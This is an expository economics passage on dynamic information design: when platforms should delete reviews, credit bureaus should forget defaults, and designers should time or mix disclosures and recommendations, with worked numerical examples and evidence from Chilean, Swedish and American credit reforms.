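*Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2024) studies this problem in a market where sellers' quality changes at random. A good seller's product is worth V to a buyer, a bad seller's is worth nothing, and either costs the seller 1. A seller gets m chances to sell per month on average. The seller's quality is redrawn at random at a rate of φ per month, and the new quality is good with probability g regardless of the old one. Every buyer leaves a correct review. Buyers compete, so they pay what they expect the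 product to be worth.

Suppose V is 2, g is 0.4, m is 1 and φ is 0.2, so quality is redrawn every five months on average. A product from a random seller is worth 0.8, less than it costs. Nothing sells unless buyers think the seller has at least a 50% chance of being good.

### How a permanent record ends trade

With a full public record, buyers learn from a bad review that the seller was bad on that date. The seller may have improved since, so t months later the probability that the seller is good is 0.4 × (1 − e^(−0.2t)). This is 0.25 after five months and 0.36 after a year, but it never rises above 0.4. Buyers need 0.5, so nobody buys from this seller again, and without sales there are no new reviews to show any improvement.

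This eventually happens to every seller. In the example, a good seller makes an average of nine more good sales before a bad one. If buyers knew every seller's quality at the start, 40% of sellers could trade at first, about 3% after two years, and none in the long run. By then 40% of the excluded sellers would be good again, but nobody would know which ones. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo prove that a full public record eventually ends all trade whenever the average product is worth less than it costs.

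The market fails because trying out an excluded seller mainly benefits other people. The buyer bears the loss if the seller is still bad, but if the seller has improved, the buyer's review helps everyone who trades with that seller later.

### Recommend some sellers at a loss

The designer can get buyers to take these risks by hiding the reviews and showing only whether it recommends each seller. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo prove that the best rule recommends every seller whose probability of being good is above some threshold z. After a bad review, a seller's probability drops to zero, and the designer doesn't recommend the seller again until it climbs back to z.

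Let q be the share of recommended sellers who are good. Two things change this share. Redrawing moves it toward g, at a rate of φ(g − q). Bad reviews remove bad sellers at a rate of m(1 − q), and in the long run equally many sellers return from waiting, of whom a share z are good. The two effects balance when

φ(g − q) + m(1 − q)z = 0, so q = (φg + mz) / (φ + mz).

Buyers follow the recommendation if qV is at least 1, which means

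z ≥ (φ/m) × (1 − gV) / (V − 1).

In the example, the minimum is 0.04. The threshold must also be below g, because the probability for an excluded seller never reaches g. Trade can therefore last only if the minimum is below g. In the example, trade could last unless quality were redrawn more than twice a month, because reviews would then go out of date too quickly to be useful.

The best threshold depends on how many sellers are kept waiting. The wait is T = (1/φ) × ln(g / (g − z)) months, and for every recommended seller there are m(1 − q)T sellers waiting. The average gain per seller per month is then

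m(qV − 1) / (1 + m(1 − q)T),

which is highest when

ln(g / (g − z)) = [z + (φ/m) × (zV − 1) / (V − 1)] / (g − z).

With the numbers above, z is about 0.248 and the wait is 4.8 months.

| Wait after a bad review | Sellers recommended | Recommended sellers who are good | Average gain per seller per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 69% | 56% | 0.083 |
| 3 months | 51% | 68% | 0.190 |
| 4.8 months | 44% | 73% | 0.202 |
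| 12 months | 28% | 79% | 0.162 |
| 24 months | 17% | 80% | 0.103 |
| Forever | 0% | – | 0 |

A designer who always knew each seller's quality could achieve 0.4, so the best rule gets about half of that. A wait that is too long does less harm than one that is too short. Waiting a year instead of 4.8 months reduces the gain by a fifth, while waiting only one month reduces it by more than half. If the wait were half a month, fewer than 50% of recommended sellers would be good, so buyers would ignore the recommendations.

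A sale by a seller at the threshold loses 0.50 on average, since the product costs 1 and its expected value to the buyer is 2 × 0.248. But about a quarter of these sellers are good, and each of those makes nine more good sales and one bad one on average, for a gain of 8. The designer therefore accepts an expected loss of 0.50 now for an expected gain of about 2 later. Waiting longer would raise the share of sellers who are good, but it would also leave more sellers idle after they have recovered.

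Buyers accept this because they can't tell the returning sellers from the rest. They pay 1.46 for a product from any recommended seller and break even on average, so the sellers get the whole gain. A monopoly platform could take all of it with a fee of 0.46 per sale, and Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo show that the platform would choose the same threshold.

### Why good reviews have to go first

A platform can get the same result without recommendations by deleting reviews on a schedule. In the example, it would show each bad review for 4.8 months, during which nobody would buy from the seller, and then remove it. If it never showed good reviews, every other seller would have a blank record. These would be exactly the sellers it would otherwise recommend, and 73% of them would be good.

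Showing good reviews as well makes blank sellers look worse, because many good sellers no longer have a blank record. If good reviews stayed up for one month, 54% of blank sellers would be good. At two months only 40% would be, and buyers would refuse to buy from them. Blank sellers would then get no reviews, and the market would close as it does under a permanent record. This platform can show good reviews for at most 1.25 months, about a quarter as long as it shows bad ones.

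Keeping a good review also has a stronger effect than keeping a bad one. A bad review stops sales for a fixed time, but a good review leads to another sale, which often brings another good review. A good seller can therefore stay out of the blank group for much longer than any single review lasts.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo apply this to several existing rules. In 2008 eBay began basing its main score on only the last year of feedback, and they suggest that it should have considered different periods for positive and negative feedback. They also think that credit bureaus in France and New Zealand have safer rules than those in Australia or the United States, at least for risky borrowers. European law lets people make search engines remove old links about them. People will use this right to remove bad news but not good news, so the good news stays up too long.

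This advice applies to markets where the average seller is not worth buying from. If the average product is worth more than it costs, sellers with old bad reviews eventually find buyers again even if no records are deleted. Full disclosure is still not the best policy, because buyers wait too long before giving a seller another chance.

The rule also has to change if sellers plan ahead. A seller who has recovered but still has a bad review might give the next product away to get a good one. If sellers are very patient and can afford the loss, preventing this requires a threshold of at most (φ/m) / (V − 1), which is 0.2 in the example. At that threshold, the wait would be 3.5 months and the average gain would fall slightly, to 0.196. A higher cost of making good products is a bigger problem. At a cost of 1.4, the minimum threshold rises from 0.04 to 0.2, and at 1.6 no rule can sustain trade.

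### The case for keeping repayments

American credit bureaus do the opposite of what Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo recommend. The Fair Credit Reporting Act makes them drop a bankruptcy after ten years and other bad marks after seven, but they can report repayments indefinitely. In *Bankruptcy*, Elul and Gottardi (2014) show when it makes sense to forget defaults and keep repayments.

In their model, some entrepreneurs are safe and always succeed. Others are risky and succeed more often if they work hard, but lenders can't see how hard they work. Nobody changes type, so a single failure proves that an entrepreneur is risky.

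For example, suppose a project needs a loan of 1 and returns 1.5 if it succeeds. A risky entrepreneur succeeds 80% of the time with hard work, which costs them 0.15, and 50% of the time without it. The project is worth doing with hard work, because it returns 1.2 on average and costs 1.15 in total. But a lender who knows that the borrower is risky must charge at least 1.25. The borrower keeps at most 0.25 after a success, so hard work adds at most 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to expected profit, half of what it costs. The borrower wouldn't work hard, and the lender would have to charge 2, which is more than the project returns. So anyone with a failure on record gets no loan.

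If the bureau deletes the failure, the borrower is mixed in with others again. Suppose 90% of that group are safe. The lender can then charge 1.02, and hard work adds 0.144 to expected profit. This is slightly less than its cost of 0.15, but the fear of losing future loans makes up the difference. Borrowers will only have this fear if the bureau keeps at least some failures on record. Elul and Gottardi find that some forgetting is best when the cost of hard work is low enough and safe borrowers are common enough, while complete forgetting is best only in extreme cases. If the cost of hard work is very high, forgetting only gives more loans to people who won't work hard. Deleting repayments doesn't help in this model, because it weakens the reward for success and doesn't improve the reputation of people who have failed.

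In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's market, deleting defaults while keeping repayments forever would end all trade if average quality is low. The two papers disagree mainly because they assume different things about whether quality lasts. Elul and Gottardi assume that borrowers are safe or risky for life, and that every new generation brings more safe borrowers with blank records. The blank group therefore stays good enough to lend to, however long the bureau keeps records of repayments. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, sellers' quality changes and no new sellers arrive, so keeping good reviews removes good sellers from the blank group. Hidden effort probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because when Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo add it in an extension, the same deletion rule still works if effort is not too burdensome.

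A platform could get some idea of which model fits by looking at how well sellers with no visible reviews sell. If they sell reasonably well, the platform has less reason to worry about keeping old praise.

### Sellers who wait for a clean record

Dishonest sellers can also plan around a fixed deletion date. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) models buyers who each see only a seller's last few periods and think there is a small chance that the seller is a commitment type who never cheats.

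Suppose the record covers the last 12 periods. If a seller cheats, the next 12 buyers can see that the seller is an opportunist. They still trade, and each trusts the seller a little more than the previous buyer did, because they know the seller wants a clean record and has a reason to behave until the bad result drops out. When it does, the next buyer can't distinguish the seller from the honest type. Trust is then at its highest, so the seller cheats again.

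Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. The buyers who know the truth profit from the seller's good behavior while the bubble grows, and the loss falls on a later buyer who sees only good results, so a spotless limited record is the riskiest kind to trust. Still, limiting the record keeps the seller honest for most of the cycle, which a full public record might not do, because a seller exposed once would stay exposed forever.

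Deleting bad marks can also eliminate the incentive to cooperate. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025), people deal with one partner when young and another when old, and the second partner can see whether they exploited the first. Suppose 40% of people are honest, the rest are strategic, and exploiting a cooperative partner gives a payoff of 1.5 instead of 1. About 41% of the strategic young people cooperate with a partner who has a clean record if bad marks are never deleted, but none do if one in six is deleted before the second meeting. A bad mark in this model affects only one later meeting, so it is a weak deterrent even without deletion. Deletion would have much less effect on a seller with hundreds of future sales.

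### Hide the date of the offense

Even when a bad mark lasts long enough to deter people, buyers or lenders may refuse to punish those who have one. *Community Enforcement of Trust* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2018) studies borrowers who can choose to default and sometimes can't avoid it. Each lender meets a borrower once and cares only about that loan. The record covers only a limited number of past periods.

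Suppose borrowers repay only if a default would cost them at least three extra periods without credit, and a default stays on record for three periods. A borrower whose default is about to disappear has as much to lose from a new default as someone with a clean record, so she would repay. A lender who can see the date of her default therefore lends to her. This shortens the punishment to two periods, too short to make anyone repay. A longer record doesn't help, because lenders would again forgive the oldest defaults, then the next oldest, and so on until no punishment was left. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that there is no lending in any equilibrium that is robust to small random changes in payoffs.

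Their solution is to tell lenders only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last three periods, and not when. The flagged borrowers then differ in ways that the lender can't see:

| Periods left on the flag | Extra periods without credit after a new default | Would repay a loan now? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 3 | Yes |

Only a third of flagged borrowers would repay. If a lender earns 1 from a borrower who means to repay and loses more than 0.5 on one who doesn't, lending to flagged borrowers loses money on average, so lenders have reason to carry out the punishment by refusing. The designer has in effect created adverse selection on purpose. If loans are more profitable than that, the flag may have to last longer than borrowers' incentives alone require. Alternatively, lenders may sometimes lend to flagged borrowers. Those who default again stay flagged for longer,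 which keeps the share who would repay low enough to discourage further lending.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's platform can safely show the dates of bad reviews, since buyers avoid those sellers because they expect bad products, not to punish the sellers. Even just before a bad review is deleted, it still means only a 25% chance of a good product. If the main problem is that sellers choose to cheat, a platform should hide the dates.

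### What happened when credit bureaus deleted records

The best evidence comes from credit markets. In 2004, David Musto studied Americans whose bankruptcies had reached the ten-year limit for staying on credit records. Elul and Gottardi report his finding that, for people with few other bad marks, credit scores rose by 19% and credit card limits by $1,800 when the bankruptcy was removed. After getting new credit, these people defaulted more often than others with similar scores who had not defaulted before. In a 2016 study cited by Bhaskar and Thomas, Will Dobbie and colleagues found that the rise in scores was equivalent to a fall in predicted default risk from 32% to 29%.

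The extra defaults show only that the old bankruptcies were still informative, though Musto took the results as a sign that the limit is a bad policy. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's best policy would produce the same pattern, since returning sellers in the example have a 25% chance of being good, compared with 73% for recommended sellers as a whole. To judge the limit, one needs to know what happened to everyone else's credit.

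Two studies of the whole market reached opposite conclusions. Marieke Bos and Leonard Nakamura studied a Swedish reform that shortened how long bureaus could report defaults. According to Elul and Gottardi, lenders became stricter with people who had poor credit histories, and defaults rose, but so did total lending. Bos and Nakamura thought the reform was probably beneficial.

In Chile, a 2012 law made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about 21% of adults. Andres Liberman, Christopher Neilson, Luis Opazo and Seth Zimmerman used bank data to predict each borrower's risk of default with and without the deleted information, then compared people whose predicted risk rose with those whose risk fell. Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who now looked safer and fell by 6.4% among those who now looked riskier. The riskier-looking group was larger, and total borrowing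 fell by 3.5%. The people who lost most were poorer borrowers who had never defaulted but had short credit histories, because lenders could no longer distinguish them from defaulters. In Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Zimmerman says that restrictions on information often hurt the kinds of people they are intended to help.

The Chilean result is consistent with the theory, because the law wiped out recent defaults along with old ones, while Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo want bad records to stay until a good share of the people have recovered. In their numerical example, cutting the wait after a bad review from 4.8 months to one month would reduce the total gain by more than half. The Swedish reform only shortened an existing limit, which may be why it turned out better.

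In 2017, American credit bureaus removed all public records other than bankruptcies from credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that a year later, people who had a record removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt. As in Chile, the change hurt people with clean records who resembled those whose records were deleted. Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted from groups in which such records had been common to groups in which they had been rare.

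Comparisons between countries are less useful. Elul and Gottardi found that over 90% of the 113 countries with credit bureaus in 2007 limited how long bureaus could report bad information. They also found that countries without a limit tended to have less private credit relative to GDP. But these countries differ in many other ways, and lenders in places with little credit may most want long records.

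All of these reforms removed bad records, so they can't show whether good records should be deleted sooner than bad ones, as Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo argue. A platform that wanted to find out would have to run its own experiment.

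## Time the release of what the designer already knows

In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's market, the platform learns nothing more about an excluded seller until someone takes the risk of buying. Some designers can learn without a sale, as a certifier does by inspecting a workshop. They only have to decide when to release what they learn.

In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) studies this timing choice using the example of a worker who stops working to check email once an unread message is likely enough. The employer wants the worker to keep working and controls the beep that announces new mail.

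In a phone-market version of the model, a seller starts out good and permanently turns bad at a rate of 1 a year. The designer sees the change immediately, but buyers see only any warning the designer has issued so far. As before, buyers gain 1 from a good phone and lose 1 on a bad one, so they stop buying once the chance of a bad seller exceeds 1/2. The designer wants trade to last as long as possible.

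If the designer stays silent, the chance that the seller has turned bad after t years is 1 − e^(−t). This reaches 1/2 after ln 2 ≈ 0.69 years, and trade ends. If the designer warns buyers immediately, trade lasts until the seller turns bad, which takes 1 year on average. If the designer instead waits 0.69 years after the change to warn buyers, trade lasts 1.69 years on average.

| Policy | Average years of trade (also the seller's gain) | Buyers' total gain |
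|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Immediate warning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Warning after 0.69 years | 1.69 | 0.31 |

(The gains count one sale a year, without discounting.)

Buyers know about the delay and still buy. A buyer who has seen no warning knows that the seller was good 0.69 years ago. The chance that the seller has turned bad since then is exactly 1/2, however long the seller has been in business. On average, buyers in the first 0.69 years gain and later buyers break even, as they did under the two-thirds rule. Compared with an immediate warning, the delay moves 0.69 from buyers to the seller and leaves the total at 2.

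At least half of the sellers trading at any date must be good, so the share trading can't exceed twice the share who are still good. After a year, 37% of sellers are still good, so at most 74% can trade. The delayed warning reaches this limit at every date, so it is the best policy no matter how impatient the designer is.

Unlike the two-thirds rule applied afresh each quarter, the delay also works when buyers remember every past message, because they learn no more from those messages than the designer intended.

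The more cautious buyers are, the less time the designer can delay a warning. With a threshold of p, the longest delay is −ln(1 − p) years. Buyers who tolerate only a 10% chance of a bad seller will accept a delay of 38 days, which extends trade by about a tenth. The delay also works only if buyers have no other source of news. If they could read accurate reviews, they would find out long before the warning that a seller had turned bad.

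The seller in this example can't prevent the decline. If care could prevent it, delaying the warning would only slightly weaken the seller's reason to take care. A seller who discounts the future at 10% a year would lose about 7% less from turning bad than if the warning were immediate.

### When sellers can recover

Ely also covers a state that can switch back. Suppose bad sellers take two years on average to recover, so that a third of sellers are good in the long run. Trade eventually stops if the designer reveals nothing, and a third of sellers trade if the designer always reveals the truth. Under the best policy, the designer readmits each seller as soon as they recover, along with one seller who is still bad. Half of the readmitted sellers are then good, so buyers accept them, and two-thirds of sellers trade in the long run.

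If more than half of sellers were good in the long run, the problem would be easier. Once buyers were willing to buy, the designer could stop sending messages and trade would continue forever.

### Do the best for today

The delayed warning is a *greedy* policy, which maximizes today's sales and reveals no more than that requires. The designer says nothing while buyers are willing to buy. When they are about to stop, it exposes just enough bad sellers to keep the others acceptable. The designer could get the same sales without knowing when each seller turned bad, by staying silent for 0.69 years and then exposing bad sellers at random, at a rate of 2 a year.

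Renault, Solan and Vieille (2017), in *Optimal dynamic information provision*, study when it is optimal for a designer to be greedy, meaning to maximize today's payoff without regard to later ones. Their example is an adviser who earns a fee each time a client invests. While the client is willing to invest, the adviser has no reason to speak, because he can share any news tomorrow. When the client is unwilling, the adviser must choose between using information to earn a fee today and saving it for later, when it may be more useful. The paper proves that with only two states, such as good and bad, being greedy is always optimal.

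This can fail with three states. In a market version of their counterexample, buyers gain 1 from an excellent seller, lose 1 on a terrible one and lose about 0.01 on a mediocre one. At first, 2% of sellers are excellent and 98% are terrible. Each month, each excellent or terrible seller has a 50% chance of becoming permanently mediocre.

A greedy designer recommends the excellent sellers and an equal number of terrible ones, so 4% of sellers trade. Buyers then know that the other 96% are terrible. Many of these will become mediocre, but buyers will never want them, because the group contains no excellent sellers to make up for the small loss on a mediocre one. If the designer says nothing in the first month, nobody trades. But in the second month, 1% of sellers are excellent and 50% are mediocre, and the designer can recommend all 51%. Waiting means giving up trade by 4% of sellers in the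 first month so that 51% can trade in the second.

Renault and colleagues consider such cases unusual. They study markets like this one, where random shocks redraw a seller's state from a fixed distribution. The greedy policy is optimal if the mix of sellers starts at its long-run level, and from any other start, some optimal policy eventually becomes greedy. They also write that, with three states, the greedy policy fails only if the designer is very patient, the state changes very slowly and the two bad states are almost equally bad. That list is unreliable, because their own counterexample holds without any of these conditions.

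The greedy policy can also fail with two states if buyers choose how much to buy. In *Markovian Persuasion with Two States*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues (2022) give the example of a seller whose wine changes in quality with the weather. Suppose buyers take two cases if the chance of good wine is at least 80% and one case if it is at least 50%, while the long-run chance is 30%. The seller gains 1 from the first case and 0.5 from the second. At a current chance of 75%, the greedy policy splits buyers' beliefs between 50% and 80%, because this gains the most today. But beliefs drift down toward 30%, so buyers at 50% would stop buying almost immediately unless they got more news. The best policy sends beliefs either up to 80% or down to a level somewhat above 50%. After sending them to the lower level, the seller stays silent while they fall to 50%. If beliefs start below the long-run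 level, they drift upward and the greedy policy is optimal again.

### Pay sellers with information

A buyer who trades once has no use for information released later, so the designer can't use it as a reward. *Persuasion with Multiple Actions* (Khantadze, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2024) makes the same point about receivers who each act only once. But sellers stay in the market, and they may want information the platform has.

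*Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023) studies how to use information as a reward. In a market version, a platform sees demand as it changes, and a seller decides how much stock to hold. The seller wants stock to equal demand, but the platform earns commissions and wants the seller to hold more. Each side's loss is the squared gap between the actual stock and the stock it wants. The seller learns about demand only from the platform's reports. The platform sees the seller's choices and can make future reports depend on them.

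Suppose there are two months and no discounting. Demand in the second month equals demand in the first plus a random change with a variance of 1, and the platform wants stock to be 3 above demand. In the second month, the platform reports the exact level of demand if the seller followed its advice in the first month, and otherwise reports nothing.

If the platform also reports demand exactly in the first month, losing the second report would raise the seller's expected loss by 1, so the seller will overstock by at most 1. If the platform instead leaves the seller uncertain about current demand, with a variance of 1.25, losing the second report would raise the expected loss by 2.25, and the seller will overstock by 1.5. This lowers the platform's first-month loss from 4 to 3.5 but raises the seller's loss from 1 to 3.5.

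Ball finds that the best policy in a long relationship is to report demand with a delay that shrinks to zero. In an example using Ball's formulas, demand follows a random walk with a variance of 1 a year, both sides discount at a rate of 1 a year, and the platform wants the seller to overstock by 2. The seller starts out knowing almost nothing about demand.

| Time since the start | Age of the demand figure that the platform reports | Stock above the seller's best estimate of demand |
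|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7 months | 2.00 |
| 3 months | 3.2 months | 1.56 |
| 6 months | 16 days | 1.21 |
| 8.3 months and later | current | 1.00 |

The platform saves its best information for later because the promise of it motivates the seller the whole time. After 8.3 months, the seller knows current demand exactly. It still overstocks by 1 because demand keeps changing and the platform can threaten to stop reporting it. The yearly cost of overstocking equals what the seller would lose on average if the platform carried out that threat.

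The platform's power over the seller therefore comes from changes in demand. If demand never changed, a seller who knew it would no longer need the platform, so the platform would keep improving its reports without ever making them exact. If the platform wanted the seller to overstock by 1 or less, it could achieve that even by reporting everything from the start.

### When information comes out slowly

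A designer who is willing to reveal everything may still be able to produce evidence only gradually. In *Slow persuasion*, Escudé and Sinander (2023) limit how fast a designer can release information about a quality that never changes. Everything the designer learns becomes public.

In the phone market with a prior of 1/3, the designer tests a seller until buyers' posterior reaches 1/2. Two-thirds of sellers eventually reach it, the same share as without the limit, but nobody buys from them until they do. Suppose that after a year of testing, the average scores of good and bad sellers differ by one standard deviation. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the equivalent constant share of phones sold is 0.59, compared with 0.67 if the designer could release the information at once. The share would be 0.66 if tests gave information ten times as fast, and 0.33 if they gave it ten times as slowly.

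In this example, the limit delays information but doesn't reduce how much is eventually revealed. If buyers have more than two choices, or the designer cares about quality as well as sales, a slower designer may also choose to reveal less in the end, even though it could reveal just as much by taking longer.

A designer may also be learning while it persuades. Suppose each buyer wants a single phone and can wait a month. The designer now has one review that is right four times in five, and next month it will know the phone's quality for certain. As in the earlier one-review example, it can sell to 57% of buyers now. The other buyers learn that their phone had a bad review. Next month the designer recommends the good phones among those left unsold and an equal number of bad ones, which brings total sales to 67% of buyers. It would have sold no more by waiting. *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli,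 Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) finds more generally that a sufficiently impatient designer should reveal everything it knows in each period until the buyer adopts the product.

### When the designer can't promise future disclosures

A delayed warning ends trade, so the designer would rather say nothing when it is due. The policy therefore works only if the designer can commit in advance to issuing the warning.

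Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, study disclosure without commitment. A sender who wants to be thought good gets one piece of evidence, such as an inspection report, at a random date, and can hide it but not forge it. If a bad state is permanent, as in the adapted version of *Beeps*, the sender never discloses bad evidence.

If the state can improve, the sender's timing depends on whether the evidence is dated. With dated reports, the sender shows a good report immediately, because waiting can't make it look newer, and holds back a bad report until it is so old that showing it no longer lowers the receiver's opinion. Without dates, a sender who starts with a good enough reputation may hold back good news and later present it as new. Dates help buyers here, whereas in Bhaskar and Thomas's credit market, dates led lenders to forgive old defaults too easily.

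Repetition can partly make up for a sender's inability to commit. In *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026), a sender talks repeatedly about a changing state, and the receiver never finds out whether the messages were true. The sender still does better than in a single conversation, because the long relationship restricts how often each message can appear, but not as well as with full commitment.

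A designer often needs only a weaker kind of commitment, in which it can bind itself to a rule for today's message but not for next month's. This is enough in the main case of Ball's model, where the platform's reports start with a delay. The platform can punish a disobedient seller by briefly withholding reports, then return to the policy that is best for the platform anyway.

Promises about the future matter more when the receiver makes one irreversible decision and can choose when to make it. Ely's buyers stop at a fixed probability, but *Dynamic Information Design* (2020) shows that a fixed threshold is not optimal for someone trying to detect when a state has turned bad, because the value of waiting depends on what the designer will reveal later.

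For example, suppose a platform earns advertising income while a buyer decides between two phones. The buyer thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. Choosing correctly is worth 1 to the buyer, choosing wrongly is worth 0, and each day of waiting reduces the buyer's payoff by 0.1. If the platform promises to reveal the right phone after five days, the buyer is just willing to wait, since waiting yields 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as the expected payoff from guessing now. But on the fifth day the platform would prefer to make the buyer wait five more, and a buyer who foresees this won't wait at all.

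The platform can avoid the problem by giving partial evidence throughout. The buyer's best guess is right with probability 0.5 at first, 0.6 after a day, 0.7 after two days and so on, although the evidence sometimes switches from favoring one phone to favoring the other. Each day's improvement is just enough to make up for that day's wait, so the platform never owes the buyer information for past waiting and can't gain by breaking a promise. The platform can also reveal the full answer at a random time, with a constant chance of 20% a day, which also keeps the buyer for five days on average.

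Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2026) show in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* that a designer who dislikes uncertainty about when the receiver will stop should use partial evidence to create suspense, while one who likes it should tell the receiver when to stop and what to do. Chen and Liu (2026) also find that the choice between gradual and one-time disclosure depends on the designer's attitude to this uncertainty. Koh and colleagues cite their earlier result that, when the state is fixed and there is one irreversible decision, a designer can achieve the same outcomes without commitment over time as with it.

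That result doesn't extend to every stopping problem. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies an agent who wants a decision maker to delay an irreversible step, such as taking a product off the market. If the agent can commit, it does best to promise full disclosure at a later date. Without commitment, the promise is believable only if the two sides nearly agree about the right time to act. If they disagree more, the agent has to release information gradually, and may even be worse off for controlling it. The result probably differs from Koh and colleagues' because market conditions in this model keep changing at random, so the best time to act changes too.

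Another problem is that evidence can be costly both to produce and to listen to. In *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020), the sender bears the first cost, the receiver bears the second, and neither can commit to continue. If the receiver expects the sender to give up soon, the receiver leaves, and persuasion can fail completely. When both costs are small, the equilibria range from full disclosure to the best outcome the sender could achieve with commitment. The theory then can't predict how much buyers will learn, because that depends on what each side expects the other to do.

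## Get the first ratings for new sellers

A designer can only choose when to release information that it has. It usually has none about a new seller, and on most platforms it can get some only if somebody buys from that seller.

Suppose 30% of new sellers are good, and all of a seller's phones are of the same quality. As before, a buyer gains 1 from a good phone and loses 1 on a bad one, so she needs a posterior of at least 1/2. Buying from a new seller would cost her 0.4 on average, so she declines. But an accurate review from her would be worth 0.3 to each later buyer, because 30% of the time it would lead them to a good seller they would otherwise have avoided. With only two later buyers, the purchase would already be worth the risk to buyers as a group. The first buyer bears the whole loss and gets none of that gain, so nobody goes first. (The same problem keeps sellers with old bad reviews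 out of the market.)

### Begin when the familiar seller disappoints

*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies a designer who sees every result and recommends one of two options to each buyer in turn. In the model, one purchase reveals an option's value, and buyers know their place in line.

In their example, a familiar option is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 5, and a less promising one anything from −5 to 5. In a market, these could be an established seller and a new one. The averages are 2 and 0, so the first buyer chooses the established seller. If the designer publishes the result, the second buyer tries the new seller only if the result was below 0, which happens one time in six.

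The designer does better by hiding the result and recommending the new seller to the second buyer whenever the result was below 1. When the buyer gets this recommendation, she knows only that the established seller is worth between −1 and 1. That averages 0, the same as the new seller, so she follows the recommendation.

The third buyer may hear "try the new seller" for either of two reasons. The second buyer may have tried it and found it better, or nobody has tried it and the established seller is worth somewhat more than 1. The third buyer gains in the first case and loses in the second, and the designer can raise the limit until the two cancel out. If m is the limit for one buyer, the limit n for the next solves

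(n² − m²)/12 = (216 − (5 − m)³)/360.

The left side is the expected loss from being the first to try the new seller, and the right side is the expected gain from following an earlier buyer's discovery.

| Buyer | Is the first to try the new seller if the established one is worth |
|---|---|
| Second | less than 1 |
| Third | 1 to 2.46 |
| Fourth | 2.46 to 3.57 |
| Fifth | 3.57 to 4.45 |
| Sixth | more than 4.45 |

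(The paper puts the third buyer's limit at 3.23 and finishes with the fourth buyer, but its calculation omits the chance that the new seller, once tried, turned out worse.)

The designer can therefore test the new seller within six purchases, whatever the established seller is worth. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of buyers who may have to take this risk stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many buyers follow. The average loss per buyer, relative to what a designer who could give orders would achieve, shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of buyers. If results are noisy, the designer has to test the new seller on whole blocks of buyers, and the loss shrinks more slowly.

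Testing a new seller isn't always worthwhile. If the established seller is worth 4, a buyer who tries the new one gives up 4 on average, while each later buyer has an expected gain of only 0.05. The test is therefore worthwhile only if at least 80 more buyers will follow.

As with the review aggregator, it helps to hide buyers' place in line. A buyer who is as likely to be first as last wants what is best for the average buyer, so the designer can do as well as if it could tell buyers what to choose. If buyers know roughly when they arrive, such as before, during or after rush hour, the designer does better than if they knew their exact place but worse than if they knew nothing about it.

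### Mix proven sellers with unproven ones

The method starts by itself because the first buyer is willing to try the established seller and may get a bad result. In the phone market, a buyer's alternative is to buy nothing, and the designer learns nothing from that. *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) studies this harder case. Its designer maximizes buyers' total welfare by mixing recommendations that are backed by evidence with some that aren't.

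Suppose the designer has learned the truth about each new seller with probability a, for example through its own inspections. It recommends every seller it knows to be good, who make up 0.3a of the total, and a share s of the unproven ones. It never recommends a seller it knows to be bad. A buyer who can't tell the two kinds of recommendation apart gains 1 on average from a proven seller and loses 0.4 on an unproven one, so she follows the advice if

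0.3a ≥ 0.4 × (1 − a) × s, that is, if s ≤ 0.3a / (0.4(1 − a)).

The limit is lower in Che and Hörner's main model, where the designer can find proof that a seller is good but never proof that one is bad. All the bad sellers therefore stay in the unproven group, and its average quality falls as good sellers leave. If a is the chance that the designer has identified a given good seller, the limit becomes 0.3a / (0.4 + 0.3a).

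| Chance that the designer knows (a) | Share of unproven sellers it can recommend | Same, if it learns only good news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 27% |

The first row shows why the designer needs outside information at the start. If it has none, its recommendations are guesses, so buyers ignore them and no reviews come in. Che and Hörner give two examples of outside sources: enthusiasts who will try anything, and the music service Pandora, which hires musicologists to classify songs by about 450 attributes. A designer who pays for such research should do most of it early, because each discovery also makes the next unsupported recommendation easier to believe.

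### How much faster buyers learn

Suppose that if every buyer bought from a good seller, their reviews would prove its quality in a month on average, while outside sources alone would take ten months. The designer learns only good news and discounts later gains at 10% a month. Che and Hörner's formulas then give the following results:

| Policy | Length of trials if no proof arrives | Buyers' total gain |
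|---|---|---|
| Recommend only proven sellers | no trials | 1.50 |
| Best mix that buyers will follow | 3.6 months | 1.69 |
| Make every buyer try the seller | 0.9 months | 1.89 |

(The gains are discounted and count one buyer a month.)

Under the best mix, the designer recommends an unproven seller to no buyers at first, to 9% after a month, to 19% after two months and to 31% just before it gives up, when the chance that the seller is good has fallen to 14%. A buyer would then lose 0.71 on average from another trial. Proof of quality would be worth 10 to later buyers, but outside sources would provide half of that value anyway, so the trial is worth 0.14 × 10 × 1/2, also about 0.71.

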